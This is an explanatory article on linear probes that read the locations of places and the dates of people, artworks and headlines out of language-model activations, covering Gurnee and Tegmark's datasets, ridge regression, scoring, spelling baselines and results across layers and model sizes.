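# Linear probes for the dates of events and the locations of places in language models

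## What does it mean to read a date or a place out of a language model?

A linear probe is a simple regression that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a trained language model to predict a known property of the text it processes. Researchers have used such probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of people, artworks and news events from models that learned only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) reported the best-known results in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, working mainly with Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023.

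One of the 39,585 names in their world dataset is "Caspian Sea". Suppose it is among the names held back from the fitting. It goes into the model alone, with no question attached. Partway through the computation the model holds, at the last piece of the name, a list of several thousand numbers (8,192 in the largest Llama-2). The researcher copies that list, *h*, and multiplies it by two lists of weights of the same length, *w*₁ and *w*₂, which the regression has already learned from other places:

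latitude ≈ *w*₁ · *h*  longitude ≈ *w*₂ · *h*

A linear probe estimates a place's latitude by multiplying each number in the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adding up the results, usually with a constant. A second list of weights gives the longitude. For the Caspian, the correct values are about 42 degrees north and 51 degrees east. Across places not used to fit the weights, the estimates are close enough to the true coordinates that plotting them produces a recognisable map of the world. The procedure is the same for a person such as Cleopatra, except that a single list of weights is used to estimate the year of death.

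### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model trains on one task, predicting how a text continues. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the model should give both "dog" and "cat" a high probability after "The best pet is a". The model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and names tend to break into several. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that 97% of the names of places and historical figures in Gurnee and Tegmark's data span more than one token in Pythia, another open family of models, with a median of three.

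The model begins by looking up a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer computes an adjustment and adds it to what is already there. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives the step as

*h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + *g*(*h*₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

where *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the vector at token *i* after layer *j*, and *g* is the layer's contribution. Typically *g* combines attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, with a small neural network that works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. After the final layer, one more multiplication turns the last activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

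The formula explains why Gurnee and Tegmark take the activation at the last token of a name. The sum at token *i* draws only on tokens up to *i*, so the activation at "Caspian" cannot reflect the word "Sea", and only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole name. The formula also explains why the layer matters. Before the first layer, "Sea" has the same vector in "Caspian Sea" as in "Red Sea". Anything specific to the Caspian in a later layer's activation at "Sea" must come from attention to the earlier tokens and from what the layers add once the name is complete. Earlier research on how models recall facts, which Gurnee and Tegmark build on, suggests that information about a named subject appears in the early and middle layers, typically on the subject's last token.

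### Decoding a property and asking for it

Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged. The researcher collects the model's activations for thousands of entities (named places, people, works or headlines) whose location or date is known, fits the probe's weights on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts the rest well, the activations contain information about location or date in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

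Asking a model "What is the latitude and longitude of the Caspian Sea?" is a different test from using a probe. To reply correctly, the model must interpret the question, retrieve the fact and produce the right digits in the right order. The probe bypasses these steps and everything else that happens after the chosen layer. It also adds information through its labels, which are in degrees or years, and the regression learns from them how to convert an activation into those units.

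The two methods can disagree in either direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies well, yet a linear map from one activation to another captured only the first relation. So a linear method can miss a fact that a model has learned. Critics of probing worry more about the opposite case, in which a probe extracts information that the later layers ignore. Lee and colleagues therefore separate a claim about formation (the input produces an activation from which the feature is linearly decodable) from a claim about use (the rest of the computation depends on that feature). A probe alone can test only the claim about formation, as Gurnee and Tegmark also caution when they introduce their method.

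To test whether asking for the location helps the probe, they also put the latitude-and-longitude question before each name and probed the name's last token as before. This made little or no difference to accuracy. Putting ten random tokens there instead lowered accuracy considerably, which surprised them. They explain the first result by arguing that training favors activations at a name that suit any continuation, so the location should be there whether or not the prompt includes a question about it. That seems plausible, though the effect of the random tokens shows that context does matter.

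### The linear representation hypothesis

Probing with a weighted sum relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a neural network represents features of its input as directions in the space of activations. If this is true, a weighted sum can recover whether a feature is present or how strong it is by projecting an activation onto the right direction.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim of linear storage from the claim of linear access. A linear probe tests access directly, but storage has to be inferred from the result.

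The idea that networks represent features as directions owes much of its appeal to word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In the strong version of the idea, all the features a network uses are directions, and in the weak version, some are. Researchers have found a growing number of counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, models represent the days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be counted as an exception. They want every claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset it applies to.

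A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer when the probes instead distinguished "my disc" from "your disc". Places raise a similar issue because longitude jumps from +180 to −180 in the Pacific. A longitude probe has to put Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends of its scale, although they are neighbours, so its errors there are weak evidence of how the model represents either place.

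Most of the early evidence for the hypothesis concerned features that are either present or absent, or that fall into a few categories. A probe for a present-or-absent feature, such as whether a text is in French, only needs to put the two groups on opposite sides of a threshold, at any distance from it. A probe for dates must produce projections in the right order and with the right spacing, so that 1500 and 1600 lie as far apart as 1900 and 2000. A probe for locations must do this along two directions at once. When Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear readouts work for space and time, they extended the hypothesis to continuous quantities, where it could have failed in ways that a yes-or-no test would not reveal.

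Even so, a linear probe can succeed when the activations themselves don't lie along a line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats time as a line and space as a plane or a sphere, and allows the model's representation of either to bend through more dimensions than the original has. A curve that represents time may bend a good deal while its projection onto one direction still keeps the dates in order, and a linear probe finds that projection.

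### Earlier attempts, from newspapers to small language models

Researchers found geographical information in text before modern language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, suspected that writers mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s to get vectors for 50 large US cities. This technique compresses a table of which words occur in which paragraphs, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. They then arranged the cities in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. The correlation between this layout and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Counting which city names appear within a few words of each other in a trillion-word web corpus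 gave a correlation of 0.32.

These correlations are weak. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities from memory reached about 0.8 on each axis. But the method produced its layout without using any true coordinates, which makes this a harder setting than that of any probing study since. It therefore could not distinguish north from south or east from west, and a mirror image of the country would have fitted equally well.

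*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) added supervision by training a logistic regression to predict hundreds of facts about countries and cities from their static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words around it. The facts came from Freebase, an online knowledge base, and covered 260 countries and 1,645 cities, some of which were kept out of training for testing. Latitude and longitude were the best-predicted numeric facts about countries. For cities, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88, compared with about 0.45 (ignoring the sign) for the raw similarity of the word vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the study among perhaps the first to use the now-standard probing framework.

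The regression predicted telephone calling codes well, because neighbouring countries have similar ones, but did worse than a constant guess on ISO numeric country codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order. It also misplaced Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Seychelles and Mauritius. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a cultural effect in which lesser-known islands are placed closer to prototypical beautiful ones, a mistake that a regression on word associations could easily make.

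In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) turned the exercise into a benchmark for comparing embeddings. They fitted a linear map from word vectors to three-dimensional points on a globe, which avoids the jump in longitude at the 180° meridian. They used 124 cities for training and 316 for testing. Random placement misses by about 10,000 km on average. The best embedding missed by 1,437 km and came from latent semantic analysis, the technique used in the 2009 study. Many of the worst errors were for cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe (Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor).

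Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities and found average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 km, small enough to get the continent roughly right. These errors are not directly comparable with Konkol's, whose shorter list left out ambiguous names. Within the study, the newer models showed no clear advantage over Word2Vec, a static word embedding, even though they process words in context. Liétard and colleagues called the geographic information "limited". They found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa generally beat the smaller ones, and suggested that even larger models might yield more of it.

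Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, which appeared in October 2023 and at ICLR 2024, followed that lead with larger models and more data. The largest Llama-2 has 70 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the 2021 study. The six datasets contain almost 187,000 names. Three are for place and cover the world, the United States and New York City, and three are for time and cover historical figures, artworks and headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the earlier work on word embeddings as covering a few hundred well-known cities with fairly weak correlations. That description fits the 2009 study but hardly fits Gupta's, which covered 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88.

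### A map, or the materials for one

Ruder, in the newsletter commentary *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, called the finding "pretty cool" but unsurprising after years of similar results. He asked for comparisons with older models, which Barenholtz later ran on two of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark take their probes as evidence that the model has organised places and events into coherent representations of space and time. Barenholtz offers a simpler explanation. Texts about neighbouring places share words for languages, institutions and weather, and texts about contemporaries share the vocabulary of their era, so a model that is good at predicting words will give such entities similar activations even if it has no internal map or timeline.

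Gurnee and Tegmark describe an extreme case in which a model's activations contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A regression could weight each feature by the latitude and longitude of its country's centre, and every place would be plotted at the centre of its country. The plot would look like a world map, although the arrangement of the countries came entirely from the labels used to fit the regression. The dispute is over how far real activations differ from this case. The model may hold a coherent map and timeline that the probe merely converts into degrees and years, or it may hold a large store of associations from which a regression can assemble them.

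## How is such a probe built and scored?

Building a probe starts with lists of names whose locations or dates are known. Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six. The place lists cover areas ranging from the whole world to one city, and the date lists cover periods ranging from three thousand years to ten.

| Dataset | Names | Contents | Main source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Cities, natural places, structures | DBpedia | Latitude, longitude |
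| United States | 29,997 | Cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural places, structures | DBpedia and census data | Latitude, longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, churches, transport sites, public housing | The city's open data | Latitude, longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | A dataset of 1.22 million notable people | Year of death |
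| Artworks | 31,321 | Songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 | DBpedia | Release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 | A scrape of the newspaper | Publication date |

Many entries in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, are too obscure for any model to know, so Gurnee and Tegmark used page views as a rough measure of fame. They kept artworks and places in the world dataset only if their articles had at least 5,000 views over 2018–2020, or fewer than five a day. For the United States, they dropped cities with under 500 people and most places that share a name (31 counties are called Washington, for example). They kept headlines only from the first ten pages of the print edition and from desks that cover current events, and removed any with a question mark.

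The dataset of historical figures includes only the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, with fame measured, imperfectly, by the number Wikidata assigns to each person. This cap makes the number of people per decade roughly even in recent centuries. Barenholtz divided the released list into five blocks of nearly equal size and found about 7,400 people who died between 1386 and 1599 and about the same number between 1600 and 1814, or roughly 350 a decade in both periods. Everyone who died before 1151 fits into a single block that covers two thousand years.

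### Keeping the answers out of the test

The test set for the world dataset is 20% of the names. If the training set includes names closely related to a test name, the probe can score well by giving the test name nearly the same answer as the related ones. Two songs by one band tend to come from the same few years, so Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set. In the New York data, New York University and LaGuardia Airport each consist of many listed buildings, so the researchers also kept all the buildings of a complex together.

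The names can also reveal the answer. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe on the last token could have learned one location per state name. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County", which moves the state away from the last token but leaves it in the name.

That control is only partial. Attention can still carry information from "Iowa" to "County", so for these places the probe partly tests whether the model has learned where Iowa is. Artworks raise the same problem. Their titles are often too generic to identify without the creator, so the input is "Stephen King's It", and a model that has learned only when King was writing can roughly estimate the date. A headline's wording can also reveal its date. One in the data describes pilgrims arriving in Mecca "Socially Distanced", which almost certainly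 places it in 2020.

### One activation per name

Gurnee and Tegmark run each name through the model with only the beginning-of-sequence token before it. They save the activation at the name's last token at every layer and train a separate probe for each layer.

The choice of prompt and token varies. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) also uses the activation at the name's last token, but puts the name in the question "Where is X in the world?". *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) puts city names into an unfinished sentence about latitude and longitude and averages the activations over all its tokens, which mixes the name with the words around it. For headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got better results by using the activation at a full stop added after the last word. They suggest that the model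 stores a summary of the sentence at punctuation tokens.

Trying every layer on the test names and reporting the best result slightly inflates the score. Barenholtz avoided this by setting aside a fifth of the training names and using them to choose the layer.

### Ridge regression

Stacking the activations for the *n* training names gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of one activation (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest). A second table, *Y*, holds the labels, in one column for years or two for latitude and longitude. The weights *W* have *d* rows and as many columns as *Y*, so for places the two columns are the lists *w*₁ and *w*₂ from the Caspian Sea example. Ridge regression chooses the *W* that makes this quantity smallest:

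‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The double bars with the square mean "square every entry and add them up". The first term is therefore the total squared error on the training names. The second is the total squared size of the weights, multiplied by a penalty λ (zero or more) that the researcher has to choose. A single formula gives the solution:

*Ŵ* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

Here ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a new name's activation by *Ŵ* gives the predicted label for that name.

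The regression needs the penalty because the probe has many weights relative to the number of training names. The world dataset leaves about 31,700 names for training, and a probe on the largest Llama-2 has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, so there are only about four names per weight. Without a penalty, the regression would use many of those weights to fit chance patterns in the training names.

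A small example shows what λ does. Take three people and an activation with a single number in it. After subtracting the averages, the activations are −1, 0 and 1 and the years of death are −100, 0 and 100. Then *A*ᵀ*A* = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and *A*ᵀ*Y* = 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, so the weight is

*w* = 200 / (2 + λ)

With λ = 0 the weight is 100 and the probe predicts all three years exactly. With λ = 2 the weight is 50 and the predictions are −50, 0 and 50. If the average year is 1600, the probe now predicts 1550 and 1650 for people who died in 1500 and 1700. The penalty pulls these predictions toward the mean, and a larger penalty would pull them further.

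When each activation has thousands of numbers, the penalty shrinks the scale of the predictions and also affects which numbers the probe uses. Suppose the activations had been −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which carry the same information but vary less. The weight is then 20 / (0.02 + λ), or 1,000 without a penalty and 9.9 with λ = 2. With the penalty, the predictions are all within one year of the mean, so the probe has practically stopped using that number. Ridge regression favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, so it can miss a date that the model stores in a direction with little variation.

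Liétard and colleagues used the lasso, a related method that penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares and sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

### Choosing the penalty

Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training names. For each candidate λ, this method fits the probe on all the names but one, predicts the omitted name's date or location, and records the squared error. It repeats this for every name and averages the errors. Gurnee and Tegmark then use the λ with the lowest average error. They don't use the test names in this choice.

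Done literally, this would mean fitting some 31,700 regressions for each candidate. There is a shortcut, which Stanford's *Leave one out cross-validation (LOOCV)* gives for ordinary linear regression and which also holds for ridge regression at a fixed λ:

average error = (1/*n*) Σ [(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) / (1 − *h*ᵢᵢ)]²

where *y*ᵢ is the true label of name *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction from a probe fitted on all the names, and *h*ᵢᵢ is the leverage, which measures how much a name's own label influences its own prediction. One fit is enough. In the example with λ = 2, the third person's prediction misses by 50 years and the leverage is 1/4, so the leave-one-out error is 50 / 0.75, or about 67 years. Omitting that person and refitting, with the averages unchanged, gives a weight of 33 and the same error of 67.

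In this example leave-one-out selects λ = 0, since the three points lie exactly on a line and any penalty would increase the error. If the years were instead −100, 80 and 20, which follow the activations poorly, the average squared error on the left-out points would be 6,400 with λ = 0 and about 5,100 with λ = 2, so leave-one-out would select λ = 2 over λ = 0.

In practice, researchers try a fixed list of values for λ. By default, scikit-learn's *RidgeCV*, a standard tool for this, tries only 0.1, 1 and 10 and uses the same λ for latitude and longitude. Barenholtz gave it 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, applied the same formula and the same way of choosing λ to models that process photographs.

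Leaving out one name at a time doesn't test how well the probe predicts locations in a country that is entirely missing from the training data. When the method omits a village in Kent, hundreds of other English places remain, so it selects the λ that works best for places with neighbours in the training data. Predicting locations in a missing country might require a different λ.

### Three ways to score a prediction

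The main score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the mean of the true labels. In the example with λ = 2, the errors are 50, 0 and 50 years, so the upper sum is 5,000. The lower sum is 20,000, and R² is 0.75. A probe that got the order backwards and predicted 100, 0 and −100 would score 1 − 80,000/20,000 = −3. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark average the R² of latitude and the R² of longitude.

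R² depends on how widely the labels are spread, so it is a poor way to compare precision across datasets. The years of death in the historical list have a standard deviation of somewhat over 400 years, so a typical error of a century would give an R² of about 0.95. The artwork dates span only seventy years. If they were evenly spread, their standard deviation would be about 20 years, and the same error would give an R² of −24.

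Spearman correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the true and predicted values. The shrunken predictions of −50, 0 and 50 are in the right order, so they score a perfect 1, even though their R² is 0.75. A high Spearman correlation with a low R² usually means that the probe orders the values correctly but gets their scale or starting point wrong.

Gurnee and Tegmark added a third measure, proximity error, because the same error in kilometres matters more in some regions than in others. Boston, Philadelphia and Washington all lie within 500 km of New York, so a prediction for New York that misses by 500 km could belong to any of several major cities. Only a few small towns lie that close to Yakutsk in Siberia, so a prediction that misses by the same distance is still closer to Yakutsk than to any other city.

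The proximity error for a place is the fraction of the probe's test-set predictions that lie closer to the place's true location than the prediction for that place does. Suppose there are 8,000 predictions, of which 400 fall within 500 km of New York and 8 within 500 km of Yakutsk. A 500 km miss then gives a proximity error of 0.05 for New York and 0.001 for Yakutsk. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predictions unrelated to the true locations average 0.5.

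Proximity error depends on which other names are in the list. Adding a thousand places in New Jersey would raise the error for New York even if its predicted location stayed the same. Liétard et al. and Barenholtz report average or median error in kilometres, which is easier to compare between studies.

### Longitude is a circle

Gurnee and Tegmark label each place with its latitude and longitude in degrees, and the regression treats both as positions on a straight line. This does little harm for latitude, but longitudes −180 and 180, at opposite ends of that line, are the same meridian.

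A regression on raw longitude ignores the fact that 180° and −180° are the same meridian. If a place on the equator is at 179° and the probe predicts −179°, the two points are 2° apart, or about 222 km, but the regression computes a gap of 358° and a squared error of about 128,000. A prediction that is wrong by 90°, a quarter of the way around the Earth, has a squared error of 8,100, so the fit penalizes the near miss almost sixteen times as heavily. The same problem affects the scores. When Barenholtz tested a probe on Oceania after fitting it on the other continents, the median longitude error for one model was 181°, although no two meridians are more than 180° apart.

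Degrees of longitude also shrink toward the poles. At 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, a degree covers half the distance it does at the equator, but being off by one degree adds the same amount to the probe's error in both places.

Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems by replacing squared error with distance over the Earth's surface. For a true point at latitude φ₁ and longitude θ₁ and a predicted point at φ₂ and θ₂, the haversine formula gives

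distance = 2*r* · arcsin √[sin²((φ₁ − φ₂)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((θ₁ − θ₂)/2)]

where *r* is the Earth's radius. For the two points on the equator, the longitude term is sin²(179°), which equals sin²(1°), and the distance comes out at the correct 222 km. The cosines take care of the shrinking degrees.

This loss has no one-step solution like the ridge formula, so Chen and colleagues fitted the probe by gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps. They tried both losses on GPT-Neo, a small open language model. With squared error, the cities of each country formed shapeless blobs, and China and Japan overlapped, while with the distance loss each country's cities gathered in roughly the right territory. They take the better map as further evidence that the model has learned the geometry of the world, but that claim is too strong, because the distance loss already contains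 the geometry of the sphere and they compared the maps by eye. The new loss lets the probe output 181° for a place at −179° without a penalty, but the probe still computes longitude as a weighted sum. If the model's activations arrange places in a closed ring, that sum cannot rise steadily all the way round.

The other remedy changes the labels and keeps ridge regression as it is. It replaces latitude φ and longitude θ with a point on a globe of radius 1:

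(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (cos φ cos θ, cos φ sin θ, sin φ)

*CartoVec* (2026), a method for turning coordinates into vectors for mapping tasks, uses this conversion because it removes the jump at the 180° meridian and the problem at the poles, where every longitude is the same point. The points at 179° and −179° become (−0.9998, 0.0175, 0) and (−0.9998, −0.0175, 0), which are 0.035 Earth radii apart, or 222 km again. Straight-line distance through the globe always rises with distance over the surface. *HF-SID* (2026), which describes a search system for location-based services, gives the straight-line distance as 2*R* sin(*d*/(2*R*)), where *d* is the surface distance and *R* is Earth's radius.

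Konkol and colleagues had already used three-dimensional labels for word embeddings in 2017. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a short online post, applied them to Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, and reported an average error of 535 miles measured through the Earth. The post first removed some 7,000 places whose country the model could not name, so the average covers only places the model was known to recognise. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, used three-dimensional labels for 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky, and scored the result by R² and by the median angle between true and predicted positions. An angle is a convenient score because a weighted sum need not land on the surface of the globe, and the ridge penalty tends to pull predictions inside it.

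### Who and what is in the data

The world dataset comes from English Wikipedia alone, and Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that it leans toward the English-speaking world. Barenholtz's counts by continent, which cover about 82% of the places, are 9,953 in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. R² counts every place equally, so a probe could do badly across Africa without lowering its R² much. Godey and colleagues found larger errors in the Southern Hemisphere, and a mild tendency for errors to be smaller for countries named more often in the training text.

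Types of place are unevenly spread as well. The list has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe could learn to place any name ending in "railway station" at about 53° north and 2° west, and it would often be nearly right without any information about the particular station.

Some place names are too ambiguous to identify without context. Fully is a town in Switzerland, but a model given only the word "Fully" is unlikely to represent the town. Such errors lower the score because the test omits context, whether or not the model encodes the town's location.

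Locatelli and colleagues found a similar skew toward Europe and North America in their photographs. To keep Paris from outweighing a whole region elsewhere, they divided the globe into cells along administrative boundaries and took at most five images from each.

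## How accurately can dates and places be recovered, and from which models and layers?

Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes explained between 22% and 91% of the variance in their targets, depending on the dataset and the model. The table gives their R² on the test names for the three sizes of Llama-2, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The last column, calculated by Garg (2026) in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives the R² of a regression that uses only the spelling of the names.

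| Dataset | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

Every score rises with model size, slightly for world places and a good deal for headlines. Scores are harder to compare across datasets, because R² depends on how spread out the dates or places are. If the dates in each dataset were spread evenly across its period, the 70B model's scores would correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about seven years for artworks and a year and a half for headlines, even though headlines have the lower R².

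### How much comes from spelling

Garg counted every run of two to four characters in each name and fitted regressions to the counts, using the same training and test names as Gurnee and Tegmark. Spelling alone explains about 60% of the variance for world places and historical figures. It is informative because names follow local languages, and the rewritten American place names still contain their state.

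Garg then works out how much of the remaining variance the probe explains:

share = (R² − spelling R²) / (1 − spelling R²)

For world places, the probe on the 70B model closes (0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77, of the gap between the score from spelling alone and a perfect score. The share is 0.86 for artworks, 0.75 for places in the United States, 0.58 for historical figures and 0.54 for headlines. By this measure the result is strongest for artworks, where spelling helps little, possibly because no creator appears in both the training and the test set. The result for historical figures is weaker than their raw score suggests, and with the 7B model their share is below half.

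These shares are approximate. A better regression on the letters might raise the spelling score and lower the shares. But Garg assumes that a perfect probe would reach an R² of 1, and if the true limit is lower, the shares should be higher.

In New York, the 7B probe scores lower than Garg's regressions on the spelling of the place names, and the 70B probe's 0.359 is within the margin of error of the spelling score (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score because most of the places are obscure. The largest model had its best relative performance here, which led them to suggest that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. But a larger model may just make better use of the boroughs and numbers that many of the names contain. The comparison is a little unfair to a linear probe because Garg allowed nonlinear regressions, but Gurnee and Tegmark's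 own nonlinear probes scored even lower on New York. These scores are not good evidence of a city map in any of the three models.

### Errors in years and kilometres

Barenholtz repeated the measurement on Llama-2-7B for two of the datasets and got almost the same scores, 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death. The median error for year of death was 95 years, so the probe would typically place someone who died in 1700 at around 1600 or 1800. That is good for a list that covers three thousand years, but too imprecise to put contemporaries in order.

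Some of the errors are much larger than the median error. The dates have a standard deviation of a little over 400 years, so an R² of 0.78 implies a root-mean-square error of at least 190 years, about twice the median. A minority of people whose predicted dates are far off must account for much of the squared error.

For places, the median error was about 3 degrees of latitude (about 330 km) and 8 degrees of longitude (about 890 km at the equator and 570 km at 50° north), this time on random splits of the list. The median distance error was about 760 km, but that figure covers only places with an entry in Wikipedia2Vec, a published set of vectors for Wikipedia articles that Barenholtz also probed.

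Linear probes on Llama-2-7B reach an R² of about 0.9 on places with an entry and about 0.7 on the 695 test places without one. For year of death, the scores are 0.82 for people with an entry and 0.68 for those without. The names without an entry are probably more obscure, so the model will have seen less text about them.

### Which layers

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models. In all six datasets, R² rose smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

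They started at layer 1, after the model has already done some processing. Barenholtz also probed layer 0, where the activation is just the fixed vector for the last token of the name:

| Llama-2-7B | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Layer 0, average over the name's tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Layer 24 of 32, last token | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

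The score in the first row is surprisingly high, given that the vector is the same for the Caspian Sea and the Red Sea. The last token of a name presumably gives some information about the name's language, and so about its region. Averaging over all the tokens helps a lot with people and only a little with places. The remaining gain, between 0.26 and 0.35, comes from how the layers process the tokens.

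Godey and colleagues found that the best layer was generally the last one. This conflicts with the plateau less than it seems to, because small differences decide which layer scores highest where the curve is nearly flat, and most of their models were smaller than Llama-2. Barenholtz's scores at layers 19 and 24 are also within about 0.01 of each other, although they come from different splits.

The best layer for reading a date may not be the best one for changing it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a study of birth years in Llama-2-7B, uses layer 8 because interventions there had the most effect on the model's output. Probe scores in Gurnee and Tegmark's curves are still rising at that depth.

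### The effect of the prompt

Asking for a place's coordinates or an artwork's release date helped little. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried questions that mentioned the United States or New York, since a name like "City Hall" could refer to many places. These made little difference too, so ambiguous names are probably not the main reason for the low New York score.

Random tokens before the name may have reduced the probes' accuracy more than a question did because they were different for every name, which added variation unrelated to location or date. A fixed question puts the same words before each name, so it may shift all the activations in a similar way, which the regression can adjust for.

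Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, though by less. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that capitals interfere with how the early layers assemble a name from its tokens. A name in capitals usually splits into different, less familiar tokens. Of the changes they tried, only adding a full stop after headlines clearly helped.

### Larger models and more training text

Godey and colleagues ran the world test on about ten families of models, including GPT-2, BERT and Pythia. Many of these models were far smaller than Llama-2, but even the tiny ones yielded a rough map of the world. Within each family, accuracy rose steadily with size.

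A larger model also has longer activations, which could raise the score on their own by giving the regression more input variables. Godey and colleagues checked this by joining each activation to a copy of itself. The scores fell slightly, and they concluded that length was not the cause, but the check is weak because a copy adds no new information. Barenholtz's better check compresses every activation to the 300 directions along which the activations vary most. Most of the gap between Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B remains with these equally long inputs. Llama-2-7B still reaches 0.86 for latitude and 0.76 for year of death, compared with 0.74 and 0.67 for Pythia-2.8B.

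The gap between Llama-2 and Pythia is large in Gurnee and Tegmark's results too. Their largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters, nearly as many as the smallest Llama-2, so size cannot explain the gap. They suspect the cause is the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. This is plausible, but the two families were also trained on different text, and Gurnee and Tegmark did not vary the amount while keeping everything else fixed.

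The kind of training text may also affect accuracy. Godey and colleagues were surprised to find that BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, was as accurate as a Pythia model three times its size. This may be because BERT was trained mostly on English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Two multilingual families, XLM-R and mGPT, did worse than comparable models, although their training text presumably covers more of the world.

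Accuracy did not improve with model size on one measure. Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the average proximity error for each country in the ordinary test set and then averaged over countries, which gave 0.071 for the 7B model, 0.068 for 13B and 0.071 for 70B. This average gives every country the same weight, whereas countries with many places in the list dominate R², so the improvement in R² may have come mainly from countries that the list covers well. On the other five datasets, the same kind of average fell as model size increased, for example from 0.258 to 0.182 for headlines.

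### Uneven accuracy across countries

Godey and colleagues found that as the Pythia models grew, the average squared error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink much. They measured the differences between countries with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the sum of the differences in error between all pairs of countries, divided by the number of countries times their total error. It is 0 if every country has the same error and approaches 1 if one country has all the error.

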